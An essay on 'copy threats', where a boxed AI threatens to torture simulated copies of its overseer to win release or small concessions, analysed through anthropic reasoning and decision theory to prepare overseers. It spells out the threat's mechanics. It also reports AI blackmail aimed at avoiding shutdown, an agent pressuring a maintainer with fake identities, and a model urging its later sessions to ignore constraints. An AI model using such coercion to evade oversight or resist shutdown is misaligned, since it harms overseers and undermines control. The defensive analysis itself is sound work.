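# Preparing human overseers for threats based on simulated copies and uncertainty about who they are

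## How a threat built on simulated copies works

A copy threat combines a threat to harm simulated copies of a person with the claim that the person may be one of those copies. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed such threats since the early 2000s, mostly as thought experiments. The concern in AI safety is a threat against an overseer, a person who supervises an AI system and has some power over what it may do. The system tells the overseer that it is running many simulated people who have the overseer's memories and are having this same conversation, and that any who refuse its demand will suffer. The overseer cannot tell from the inside whether they are the flesh-and-blood person (the original) or a copy. Refusing can then look personally dangerous, even if the system cannot hurt the original.

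A copy threat is an unusual form of extortion, the attempt to gain something by threatening to make someone worse off than if they had been left alone. Most extortionists need some hold over the victim, such as a secret or a hostage, but a copy threat relies on the victim's anthropic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several observers in indistinguishable situations they are.

### Dr. Evil's letter

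The philosopher Adam Elga described an early version of this kind of threat in his 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb. He receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The senders write that they have just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in their laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the letter too. If Dup goes through the motions of deactivating the station and surrendering within ten minutes, they will treat him well. Otherwise they will torture him.

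The letter opens with "Dear Sir" and an apology for not using a name, since "Dear Dr. Evil" would have been false in one of the two stations.

The letter doesn't threaten Dr. Evil himself, but Elga thinks he should still take the threat seriously. Dup has the same memories, so he could be just as confident that he is Dr. Evil, that nobody can take his station, and that a duplicate's fate doesn't affect him, and he would be wrong. Elga therefore argues that Dr. Evil should have equal credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in being Dr. Evil and in being Dup. Since his plans are not worth an even chance of torture, he ought to surrender.

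Elga separates the question of what Dr. Evil should believe from the question of how his beliefs and values should guide his action, and nearly all of the paper is about belief. This belief is self-locating, meaning it concerns who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. Dr. Evil knows that the world contains one man on the moon and one in a laboratory, but he doesn't know which of them he is.

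Elga adds, "I am not entirely comfortable with that conclusion." If the reasoning is right, Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by setting up hundreds of brains in vats, each in a mental state matching his own and each to be tortured if it *did* surrender. When he read the letter, he would then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Whoever can make the most copies wins this "brain race", regardless of whose cause is better.

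### The AI in the box

Six years later, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, applied the copy threat to "AI boxing" in a short post. A reference page on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, describes AI boxing as isolating a powerful AI so that it can interact with the world only through limited communication with a human. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, lists Armstrong's post under 2 February 2010.

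In Armstrong's scenario, a keeper named Dave has refused the AI's request for release and is about to leave the terminal. The AI says that unless Dave lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It will start the copies in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture only those who refuse to release it. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

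The opening threat appeals to compassion, so a keeper who doesn't care about simulated people can ignore it. The refined version makes the same copies a danger to Dave himself. The AI says it *will* create the copies, so Dave might answer that none exist yet. But a copy reliving those five minutes would read the same future tense and could give the same answer.

Armstrong's scenario differs from Elga's in two ways that matter for an overseer. Dr. Evil knows that the letter is true, but Dave has only the word of the AI that is threatening him. Armstrong does also ask readers to consider an AI whose design makes it trustworthy. The second difference is that surrendering saves the Earth in Dr. Evil's case but might endanger it in Dave's. An overseer could therefore accept everything Elga argues about belief and still have strong reasons, which Dr. Evil lacks, to refuse.

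### The steps of the threat

Both stories rest on the same chain of reasoning:

1. Copies exist: there are duplicates or simulated people whose experience is indistinguishable from yours.
2. You may be one of them.
3. A copy that refuses will suffer, and a copy that concedes will not.
4. So you should concede.

These steps need different kinds of support. Engineers could in principle investigate whether copies exist and what happens to the ones that refuse, since these are facts about computers and the system's conduct. No inspection can settle whether the overseer is a copy, because a good enough simulation would include a simulated inspection with the same result. The conclusion that the overseer should concede also requires a rule for deciding how to act on one's beliefs.

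The usual rule uses expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. A one-in-ten chance of losing £50, for example, has an expected value of minus £5. Applied to a copy threat, the harm an overseer should expect to suffer personally by refusing is

*c* × *N*/(*N* + 1) × *h* × *H*

where *c* is the overseer's credence that the copies exist, *N* is the number of copies, *h* is the probability that refusing brings a copy suffering it would otherwise escape, and *H* is how bad that suffering would be. The fraction *N*/(*N* + 1) assumes that, if the copies exist, the overseer is equally likely to be any of them or the original.

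With one copy the fraction is 1/2, and with a million it is 0.999999. For a fixed *c*, going from one copy to a million therefore less than doubles the overseer's personal risk. Their credence in the story matters much more. If they give a claim of a million copies a credence of 1 in 1,000, their credence in being a copy is just under 1 in 1,000, and it stays there if the system claims a billion. Large numbers matter more to an overseer who cares about the copies for their own sake, because the total suffering at stake grows with every copy.

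The overseer has to weigh this against the harm of conceding, which occurs only if they are the original, because a copy has no real system to release.

### Variants

Someone making a copy threat can alter any of these steps, most simply by threatening simulated people who are not copies of anyone. The threat then no longer includes the claim that the overseer may be one of the victims, so it is closer to hostage-taking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the word "mindcrime" for cases in which an AI's own computations do moral harm, for instance because they contain suffering conscious beings. As LessWrong's article on mindcrime points out, a simulation only has to be a person for this concern to apply. It doesn't have to be the same person as the one it models or have indistinguishable experiences. Most of the article concerns minds that an AI might create by accident while making predictions,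 but an extortionist could create them on purpose. An overseer's certainty about being the original answers the standard copy threat, but it doesn't answer a threat to harm other people.

In another variant, no copies exist yet, but the system threatens that it or a successor will make them later and have them relive this moment. The overseer is then also unsure *when* they are, and switching off the present machine may not remove the danger. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, the idea that a future AI might punish simulations of people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it. According to a MetaFilter thread, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), some readers of LessWrong suffered serious distress over such ideas, and some tried to work out how to erase the evidence from which an AI could reconstruct them. This is weak evidence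 because it is one internet forum describing another, but it suggests that such a threat can frighten people even when no AI has made it.

Another version of the threat raises the stakes and leaves every step implausible. If *H* is large enough, the product above can be enormous even when *c* is one in a trillion. Philosophers call this pattern Pascal's mugging. It puts pressure on the move from belief to action, because the overseer can think the story almost certainly false and still calculate that conceding is the better choice.

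In the last variant, the harm depends on a prediction. Predicting what a person will do may take far less detail than emulating them, which means running a mind that has their experiences. Suppose the system tells the overseer that it predicted their answer an hour ago and, if it predicted "refuse", has already harmed some simulated people. This can put some pressure on the overseer even if they are not a copy. But the link between refusing and suffering is different here, because any suffering is over before the overseer answers.

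This case separates three rules for choosing that often give the same advice:

- **Causal decision theory** tells people to choose by what their act brings about. The forecast is in the past and refusing cannot change it, so an overseer who follows this rule refuses.
- **Evidential decision theory** tells people to choose the act that would be the best news to learn they had done. Refusing would be a sign that the system forecast a refusal and that people suffered, so an overseer who follows this rule may concede.
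- **Updateless choice** means picking the policy that would have been best before the situation arose, and then following it. If the system makes threats only when it forecasts that they will work, a policy of refusing would have prevented this one, so the overseer refuses.

Precommitment is a related but more practical idea. It means binding oneself to a response in advance, so that the response doesn't depend on judgement in the moment. An overseer who gives a colleague the only release key before the conversation starts has precommitted, whatever theory of choice they hold.

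### What overseers can grant

Dave only has to decide whether to let the AI out, but real oversight is seldom that simple. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that they won't. Sceptics used to assume that highly trained, suspicious gatekeepers would stand between an advanced AI and the world, but an AI that cannot affect the world is useless.

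Overseers' actual powers are more piecemeal. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. When security monitoring detected suspicious traffic, staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Elsewhere an overseer might approve a code change, issue a password or decide whether to report an odd result.

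A copy threat could target any of these. The demand could be for something smaller than freedom, such as one more hour of running time or silence about a log entry. Small demands may be more dangerous than large ones, because granting them seems to do so little harm compared with the threatened suffering.

### Has an AI system ever made a copy threat?

As of early December 2026, searches of news coverage and research papers have found no case of an AI system making a copy threat to an overseer. Such threats may still have occurred. Developers' incident lists and the safety documents they publish with new models may contain cases that the press missed, and companies do not publish everything they see. The press has reported chatbots telling ordinary users that they live in a simulation, but those are not copy threats against overseers.

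AI systems have produced ordinary blackmail in tests. Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email, where it could find out that the executive in charge of shutting it down was having an affair. In 96 percent of trials, it threatened to expose the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. The target had power over the system and the threat demanded a decision within that power, as a copy threat would.

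The closest case involving a real person comes from the AISI tests, in which an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI cannot yet say to what extent the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise. Other recent incidents are less similar. OpenAI disclosed six on 16 September 2026. In the one behind the headline of Tech Times' *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026), a research model wrote notes urging its own later sessions to ignore their normal constraints, but the notes threatened nobody.

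People have also acted out the boxed-AI scenario in the AI Box Experiment, where one person plays the AI and tries by text to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI in five of these games and Justin Corwin in 26, and both often persuaded the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky has not released his transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell whether he used a copy threat.

The first copy threat might come from a model that is continuing a familiar story and has made no copies of anyone. Space Daily reports that in May 2026 Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Armstrong's scenario has been part of that text since 2010.

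## Should an overseer believe they may be a copy?

An overseer who hears a copy threat can be unsure whether any copies exist and, if so, whether they are one themselves. Elga's argument concerns a man who is certain that there is a copy and only has to work out who he is. But most overseers would have good reason to doubt the whole story. How much that doubt protects them is controversial, because two respectable ways of reasoning from the same numbers can give answers that differ by a factor of half a million.

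### Equal credence for indistinguishable positions

Elga starts with a case without duplicates. O'Leary is spending the night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking. Normally that would be a good reason to think there wasn't one, but he knows he would not remember one at 2:00 either, so he should be unsure what time it is.

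Dr. Evil can't use his memories to tell whether he is the duplicate either, because Dup, the duplicate in the laboratory, also remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind. Elga thinks Dr. Evil can still trust these memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but can't infer that it happened to *him*. This is useful to an overseer, who can rely on what they remember about the laboratory's computers while being unsure whether they have ever been in the laboratory. It assumes, as Elga does, that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch.

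Elga's principle, which he calls Indifference, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centred world is a possible world together with a marked person and time. The possible world settles everything about how things are, and the centre specifies who you are and what time it is. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres cannot tell their situations apart from the inside. Indifference justifies the fraction *N*/(*N* + 1) for someone who is sure that *N* copies exist.

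The restriction to a single possible world is essential. Without it, you would have to give equal credence to being an ordinary person and to being a brain in a vat with the same experiences in a quite different world, which Elga calls absurd. His principle divides the credence you already give to a world with copies in it, and sets no minimum for that credence.

### The coin and the coma

The argument for the principle runs through three cases about a man called Al, who knows the experimental plan in advance.

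- In Duplication, researchers make a duplicate of Al while he sleeps. Both wake the next morning in states they cannot tell apart.
- In Toss and Duplication, the researchers also toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads. They make the duplicate however it lands.
- In Coma, they toss the coin and make the duplicate, but let only one person wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes. If it lands tails, the duplicate does.

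The coin in the middle case makes no difference to who Al is, so whatever he should believe about his identity there, he should believe in plain Duplication too. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences when he wakes in Toss and Duplication:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 percent.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should be 10 percent.
3. His credence in heads, given that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, should also be 10 percent.

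Together these fix his credence in being Al. Call it *a*. The first two claims make the coin irrelevant to his identity, so his credence in "heads, and I am Al" is 0.1*a*, and his credence in "tails, and I am the duplicate" is 0.9(1 − *a*). The third claim then requires that

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1

and the only solution is *a* = 1/2.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two claims, so the argument depends mainly on the third. Elga defends it with the Coma case, where the person who wakes knows that "either-or" and nothing more about the coin. Before going to sleep, Al gave heads a 10 percent chance. Elga thinks the person who wakes has learned nothing about the coin since then, because somebody was going to wake up feeling just like this however it landed. If Al instead trusted his memories of being Al, he would wake and conclude with relief that the coin had landed heads. But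 the duplicate would do the same after tails, so the person who wakes would be wrong nine times out of ten.

### Is the argument circular?

The laws of probability alone do not imply the principle, so Elga has to rely on assumptions that merely seem plausible, as *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) notes. His critics attack the third claim.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Al does learn something relevant when he wakes in Coma. He was sure of his identity the night before and no longer is, and he now knows that his identity and the coin go together. What he should think about the coin therefore depends on who he thinks he is. Suppose he would wake in Toss and Duplication 90 percent confident of being Al. His credence in heads in Coma should then be

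(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 1/2

rather than 10 percent. It stays at 10 percent only if he began by splitting his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate, which is the thing Elga set out to prove. When the three authors rerun the derivation without that assumption, it simply returns whatever credence Al started with.

Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that the argument is no longer circular if one accepts the third claim as a premise, provided that the claim is credible on its own. They agree with the logic but don't find the claim credible on its own. Still, they think an even split is a reasonable default when nothing favours either identity, and they accept Elga's verdict that Dr. Evil should surrender, assuming that his fear of torture outweighs the thrill of his plans. Their objection would therefore change very little for an overseer, because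 the recommended credence stays the same even without the proof.

### Does anyone have to accept an even split?

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the principle itself. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player at a fair wheel faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same credence. The chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century is a case of uncertainty, because nobody has comparable grounds for putting a precise number on it. Weatherson thinks Al's question about who he is is more like the nuclear case, and he objects to turning ignorance, where there is no evidence either way, into a precise guide to action.

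He instead represents Al's state of mind by a range of credences, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8 or even from 0 to 1, with the same range for "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate". This treats the two possibilities alike without assigning each a credence of 1/2.

Weatherson also answers the Coma case with an analogy. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses, so she gives "the die landed 2" a credence of 1/6 and has no precise credence in "horse 2 won". Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won his bet. The two statements are now either both true or both false, and her credence about the die can become as imprecise as her credence about the horse. Weatherson thinks the same happens to Al's 10 percent credence when the coin becomes tied to his identity.

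I find this a good reply to the third claim, but it would do little to reassure an overseer. It replaces the threat's exact probability with a range from 0 to 1, which still includes near-certainty of being a copy and gives the overseer no reason to think they are the original.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and denies that rationality requires any particular split. If you wake without a clock, you are unsure of the time, but a physical process determined how long you slept, and evidence about that process can guide you. No such process assigns "you" to Dr. Evil or Dup. Once you have described both bodies, there are no further physical facts, so she sees nothing that could make an even split more correct than an uneven one. In Coma, the coin does determine who wakes, so she thinks Elga isn't justified in applying his answer from that case to one where both people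 wake.

Adlam thinks these credences mostly express how much a person cares about each of the people they might be. She imagines five copies who spend a year in comas. They are numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each is fed in proportion to its number. When they wake, before they can tell how heavy they are, all five must place the same bet on which number they have. If they want as many winners as possible, they should bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should bet on 10, just as they would if they thought they were probably the heavy one. She thinks neither choice is a mistake.

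Others think the even split can be defended without any process that assigns people to bodies. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) takes the idea that you are a random draw from a set of observers to mean only that, before you take account of your memories, you don't know which of the available sets of memories will be yours. Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, defends a more precise version of Elga's principle. One of his arguments, which Adlam quotes, is that if you lean towards being one of the two people, your twin has the same evidence and leans the same way. Adlam answers that this is a problem only if exactly one credence is rational.

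The dispute is still open, but I think an overseer should accept the even split as a working assumption. If a system really has made 99 copies of an overseer and all hundred conclude that they are the original, 99 are wrong. Adlam is right that nobody is obliged to care how many are wrong, but someone who could be any of the hundred has little reason to choose a rule that misleads 99 of them.

### How likely is it that the copies exist?

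Unlike Dr. Evil, an overseer has no guarantee that the message is true. The overseer has to estimate how likely it is that the copies exist, and then use that to estimate the probability of being one.

Let *q* be an outsider's credence that *N* copies exist. The outsider could be a colleague who has read the system's message and knows the hardware, but is not among the people the system claims to have copied. The two standard ways to proceed are the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, both defined in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017).

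Under self-sampling, you give each possible world its ordinary probability, then treat yourself as a random pick from the observers in that world who belong to your "reference class", the group you count yourself among. Under self-indication, you treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers you might be, across all possible worlds, so worlds with more such observers get more weight.

The usual illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Self-sampling gives 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing new. Self-indication gives 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows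 heads.

Elga answers 1/3, but his principle alone doesn't imply that answer. As *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) explains, the principle only makes Monday and Tuesday equally likely given tails. It doesn't justify giving all three wakings equal credence on the grounds that they feel alike.

For the overseer, self-sampling gives a credence in being a copy of

*q* × *N*/(*N* + 1)

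and self-indication gives

*qN*/(1 + *qN*)

Suppose *q* is one in a million and the system claims there are a million copies. The overseer's credence in being a copy is then about one in a million under self-sampling and one half under self-indication.

Simple counting confirms the second figure, though it looks like a mistake. Suppose there are a million equally likely worlds, and only one contains copies. The other 999,999 worlds have one overseer each, and the world with copies has 1,000,001. Of these two million overseers, a million are copies. Self-indication amounts to picking one of the two million at random, whereas self-sampling picks a world first, and that world almost certainly has no copies.

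With *q* fixed at one in a million, the credence in being a copy changes with the system's claim roughly as follows:

| Copies claimed | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 999 in 1,000 |

If *q* is 1, both formulas become *N*/(*N* + 1). Dr. Evil is certain that there is a duplicate, so both methods give one half in his case and the disagreement doesn't show up.

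The self-sampling column is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on a narrow reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the class. Armstrong's Sleeping Beauty calculation counts only the wakings in the experiment, and the formula above likewise counts only people in the overseer's exact situation. Suppose the overseer instead counts everyone alive, about eight billion people, and then takes into account that they are among the few hearing this threat. They are much more likely to be in that group if it contains a million people. With the same *q* and *N*, the self-sampling answer is then also about one half.

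*Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs* (Meacham, 2008) offers an updating rule that would keep an overseer's credence that the copies exist at its initial value, *q*, however many copies the system claims. Suppose someone has equal credence in two worlds, A and B, each with two positions she might occupy, and then learns that she is not in one of the positions in A. One rule spreads her credence evenly over the three remaining positions, so her credence in A falls to 1/3. The rule Meacham prefers keeps it at 1/2, because she has not ruled A out, and only then divides her credence within each world. Meacham admits that this rule also has counterintuitive consequences, but thinks those of Elga's account are worse.

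Self-indication also faces a well-known objection, Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely to be true. The overseer's case is somewhat similar. The colleague thinks the odds are a million to one against the copies existing, while the overseer, who has the same information about the machine, uses self-indication and thinks they are about even.

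I don't think an overseer can assume that self-indication is wrong. It has serious defenders, and every rival has problems of its own. If the system claims a million copies, *q* has to be below about one in a billion to keep the probability of being a copy under self-indication below one in a thousand. So it matters a great deal whether *q* is fixed or shrinks as the number of claimed copies grows.

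### Should a bigger claim get less credence?

The probability *q* that a system is really running the copies it claims should fall as the claimed number rises. A system can print "a billion" as easily as "a thousand", but running a billion copies takes about a million times as much computing as running a thousand, so a larger number makes a bluff more likely. Once the number exceeds the capacity of any hardware the system could plausibly reach, *q* should be close to zero. Where that limit lies, and whether a system could run even one copy, depend on facts about computers and brains.

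We can't give every number of copies the system might name a fixed minimum credence, such as one in a billion, to allow for having misunderstood the physics. "Exactly one copy", "exactly two copies" and so on exclude one another, so the credences in them can't add up to more than 1. A minimum of one in a billion for each number from one to two billion would add up to 2. This limit on the total doesn't settle the credence for any single number, though. The system chooses which number to name, and its choice is some evidence, however weak, for that number over its neighbours.

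How fast *q* falls as *N* rises also matters. If *q* falls in inverse proportion to *N*, the product *qN* stays the same, and so does the probability of being a copy under self-indication. For example, if the overseer's credence is one in a thousand for one copy, one in a million for a thousand copies and one in a billion for a million, that probability is about one in a thousand each time. If *q* falls more slowly than that, a large enough claimed number of copies makes it likely, under self-indication, that the overseer is a copy.

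Weatherson describes a case in which the number of copies grows faster than the probability of making them falls. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and rolls again for them. Each time a group is released, Dr. Evil makes two duplicates of every member. Each new round therefore has twice as many people as the last, while the chance of reaching it is only a sixth lower. Weatherson calculates that if Odysseus follows Elga's principle and also respects the known chances of the die, his credence in being the original is 9/49, or a little under one in five, when he considers only the first seven people in the sequence. As he counts further rounds, it falls towards zero.

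Weatherson uses the story against the principle. If Odysseus reasons from the die, his chance of torture is 1/6, but if he reasons from the possible numbers of people, it always seems to be more than 1/2. The conflict depends on the possibility that the rolling never stops, which a machine with finite hardware rules out. For an overseer, the story is more useful as a warning about *q*. An overseer whose credence dropped by a sixth each time a system doubled the number of copies it claimed would feel suitably sceptical, but the system could still overcome that scepticism by continuing to double the number.

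### The brain race and defensive simulations

If the number of copies can affect credences, the person under threat can make copies too, as in Elga's brain race. If Dr. Evil has installed 300 brains in vats, his credence in being Dup drops from 1/2 to 1/302.

A referee objected to Elga that Dr. Evil believes in the vats only because he remembers installing them. If he trusts that memory, the referee argued, he should also trust that he is the man who installed them. Elga answers that the memory deserves only the partial trust described earlier, because it is good evidence that Dr. Evil installed the vats but poor evidence that the person now remembering it is Dr. Evil.

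A reader of Armstrong's boxed-AI post proposed a version for overseers. The overseer promises now that if they ever build a superintelligent AI, they will have it spend a good part of a galaxy's resources on simulations of this moment. Any copy that refuses to release the boxed AI gets a surprise party and then a blissful life. A boxed AI with one small computer could run far fewer simulations, so an overseer who finds themselves in this moment is far more likely to be a copy facing a reward than a copy facing torture. The rewarded copies would come much later, but that doesn't matter because Elga's principle covers people at different times, as O'Leary's case shows.

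The race to make more copies changes when neither side's copies are certain to exist. Let *r* be the credence that *M* friendly copies exist or will exist, and suppose it is independent of *q*. Under self-sampling with the narrow reference class, the overseer's credence in being a friendly copy is close to *r* and their credence in being a threatened one is close to *q*, as long as *M* and *N* are large and *r* and *q* are small. If *r* is one in a thousand and *q* is one in a million, the overseer is about a thousand times more likely to be a friendly copy than a threatened one. Neither side gains by adding more copies, because the comparison depends only on how likely each set of copies is to exist. Under self-indication, the comparison is between *rM* and *qN*, so each side can again gain by adding copies.

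I doubt the defence would be much use in practice. The promise is easy to make, so the argument about easily made claims applies to *r* as well. As another reader pointed out, keeping the promise requires somebody to build a superintelligent AI and let it loose on the galaxy. That is a strange thing to rely on when the aim is to keep an AI contained. The proposer also concedes that the defence fails for anyone who thinks suffering matters far more than happiness. An overseer who already has good reason to think *q* is tiny doesn't need it.

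People have also considered using the tactic against the AI. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that simulations might influence a hostile AI by making it unsure whether it was in one. Bostrom briefly discusses the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, where he calls it "anthropic capture". Nate Soares has argued that clever simulation arguments won't make a superintelligence submit.

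### Bostrom's simulation argument

Some overseers who face a copy threat will already think they might live in a simulation. Bostrom made the best-known case for taking this idea seriously in his 2003 paper *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that could run them choose to, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation.

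This claim is much more general than the one in a copy threat. Bostrom's simulated people need not share the overseer's memories or be having this conversation, so Elga's principle doesn't apply to them directly. Adlam notes that the number of simulated people matters much less when they are distinguishable from you. She also thinks that supporters of the argument should conclude only that, if you care equally about all the people whose experience is identical to yours, you should have a high credence in being simulated.

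More importantly, an overseer can't learn from the argument who is running the simulation or how they treat the people inside it. Whoever runs it might punish refusing, punish conceding, or not care either way. If the overseer were in a simulation, the AI system making the threat would be too, along with everyone its release might harm.

A system could still use the argument to make its threat seem more credible. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they live in some kind of simulation. The system might say that they have already accepted most of its story. But the overseer also has to estimate how likely it is that, if they are in a simulation, this system set it up to punish refusal. If they put that at one in a million, their credence in being a copy under this threat is one in five million.

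## What someone who may be a copy has reason to do

An overseer could be 99 percent sure of being a copy and still have good reason to refuse. The choice also depends on what their answer would change if they are a copy, what it would change if they are the original, and how much they care about each outcome.

### An overseer who cares only about the task

An overseer who cares only about keeping the AI system contained should decide as if they were the original, no matter how confident they are that they are a copy. A copy has no real system to release, so the overseer's decision affects containment only if they are the original.

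This argument holds even for someone who is almost certain of being a copy. If the chance of being the original is one in a million, conceding does a millionth of the expected damage it would do if they were certainly the original, but it still doesn't help the task. Similarly, a committee member who cares only about the result should vote as if the others were tied, even if a tie is unlikely, because her vote matters only in that case.

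The argument gets stronger if all the copies make the same decision. Exact copies in an identical situation would presumably give the same answer as the original. If an overseer thinks "I'm probably a copy, so it's harmless to say yes", the original is thinking the same thing and will act on it too.

Hardly anyone cares only about the task, though, and a copy threat works on the other things people care about.

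### When self-interest favours conceding

At the other extreme is an overseer who cares only about what happens to them personally. Four quantities matter to this person:

- *p*, their credence in being a copy
- *v*, the chance that the system carries out the threat against a copy that refuses but spares one that concedes
- *T*, how bad the threatened harm would be
- *R*, the overseer's own loss if they are the original and concede

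A copy that refuses can expect to lose *v* × *T*, and a copy that concedes loses nothing. The original loses *R* by conceding and nothing by refusing. Conceding is therefore better for this overseer only if

*p* × *v* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

The left side is the personal risk calculated earlier, in shorter notation. In Dr. Evil's case, *p* is 1/2 and *v* is 1, so he should surrender if *T* is greater than *R*. An overseer's *p* depends on the arguments about self-locating belief, and *v* depends on what the system can do and what it would gain by doing it.

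To illustrate the inequality, suppose we measure harm in lifetimes, so that losing the rest of one's life counts as 1. If releasing the system has a 10 percent chance of killing the overseer, *R* is 0.1. If the threatened torture would be a thousand times as bad as dying, and there is a 10 percent chance that the system would carry it out, *v* × *T* is 100.

If *p* is one in a million, the expected loss is 0.0001 lifetimes from refusing and about 0.1 from conceding. Conceding is a thousand times worse, so the overseer should refuse. If *p* is one half, the expected loss is 50 lifetimes from refusing and 0.05 from conceding. Refusing is now a thousand times worse, so the overseer should concede. The expected losses are equal when *p* is about one in a thousand.

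Self-sampling and self-indication gave these two values of *p* in the earlier example of a million claimed copies. The advice to a self-interested overseer can therefore reverse depending on which view of self-locating belief is right, and that dispute is unsettled.

Smaller demands make conceding more attractive. Suppose the system asks only for one more hour of running time, which adds one in a billion to the overseer's chance of dying. Even with *p* at one in a million, the expected harm from refusing is 100,000 times the expected harm from conceding.

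The inequality counts only what happens to the overseer, so even if release would kill eight billion people, only the overseer's own death counts towards *R*. It describes what a purely self-interested overseer has reason to do, which is a good reason not to let one frightened person make the decision out of self-interest.

### Whom does the overseer care about?

Most overseers fall somewhere between these extremes. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory offers a way to handle their cases without first settling the credences. It replaces the question "how likely am I to be each of these people?" with the question of whom the agent cares about.

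One of his reasons is that it is hard to separate someone's credences from their rule for choosing by looking at their choices. Someone who combines self-sampling with evidential decision theory generally makes the same choices as someone who combines self-indication with causal decision theory.

Philosophers have tried to settle what credence Sleeping Beauty should have in heads by looking for "Dutch books", sets of bets that lose her money however the coin lands. The results depend on how she makes decisions. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends a credence of 1/2 and points out that if she answers 1/3 and follows evidential decision theory, she accepts a guaranteed loss. If she answers 1/2 and follows causal decision theory, she also accepts a bet that critics use against her. The paper attributes this to causal decision theory, since on Monday her Tuesday decision is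 still in the future. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) avoids the problem by having her maximise the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected winnings. She then bets consistently before and after falling asleep, and no Dutch book works against her.

Armstrong's theory uses only the ordinary probability of each world, as an outsider would judge it, together with the agent's goals and the fact that identical copies choose alike. He illustrates it by offering Beauty a coupon each time she wakes, which pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she will give all her winnings to a cause. If she pays *x* pounds, she loses *x* once after heads and gains 1 − *x* twice after tails. Her expected gain is

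1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

so she should pay anything up to about 67p. A Beauty who wants to maximise the total welfare of all her wakings should do the same. One who cares about their average welfare counts the gain after tails only once, so she should pay no more than 50p. These are the prices that people with credences of 1/3 and 1/2 in heads would naturally pay, but here both Beauties give the coin the same even chance.

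Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong considers a variant in which a coin toss decides whether researchers create one person or two. A *physically* selfish person cares about one particular body and places no value on a world that contains only the other one. A *psychologically* selfish person also cares about that world, because whoever lives in it has the same mind. The physically selfish person should pay up to 67p for the coupon and the psychologically selfish person up to 50p. Armstrong takes this difference as a sign that selfishness is not a stable concept.

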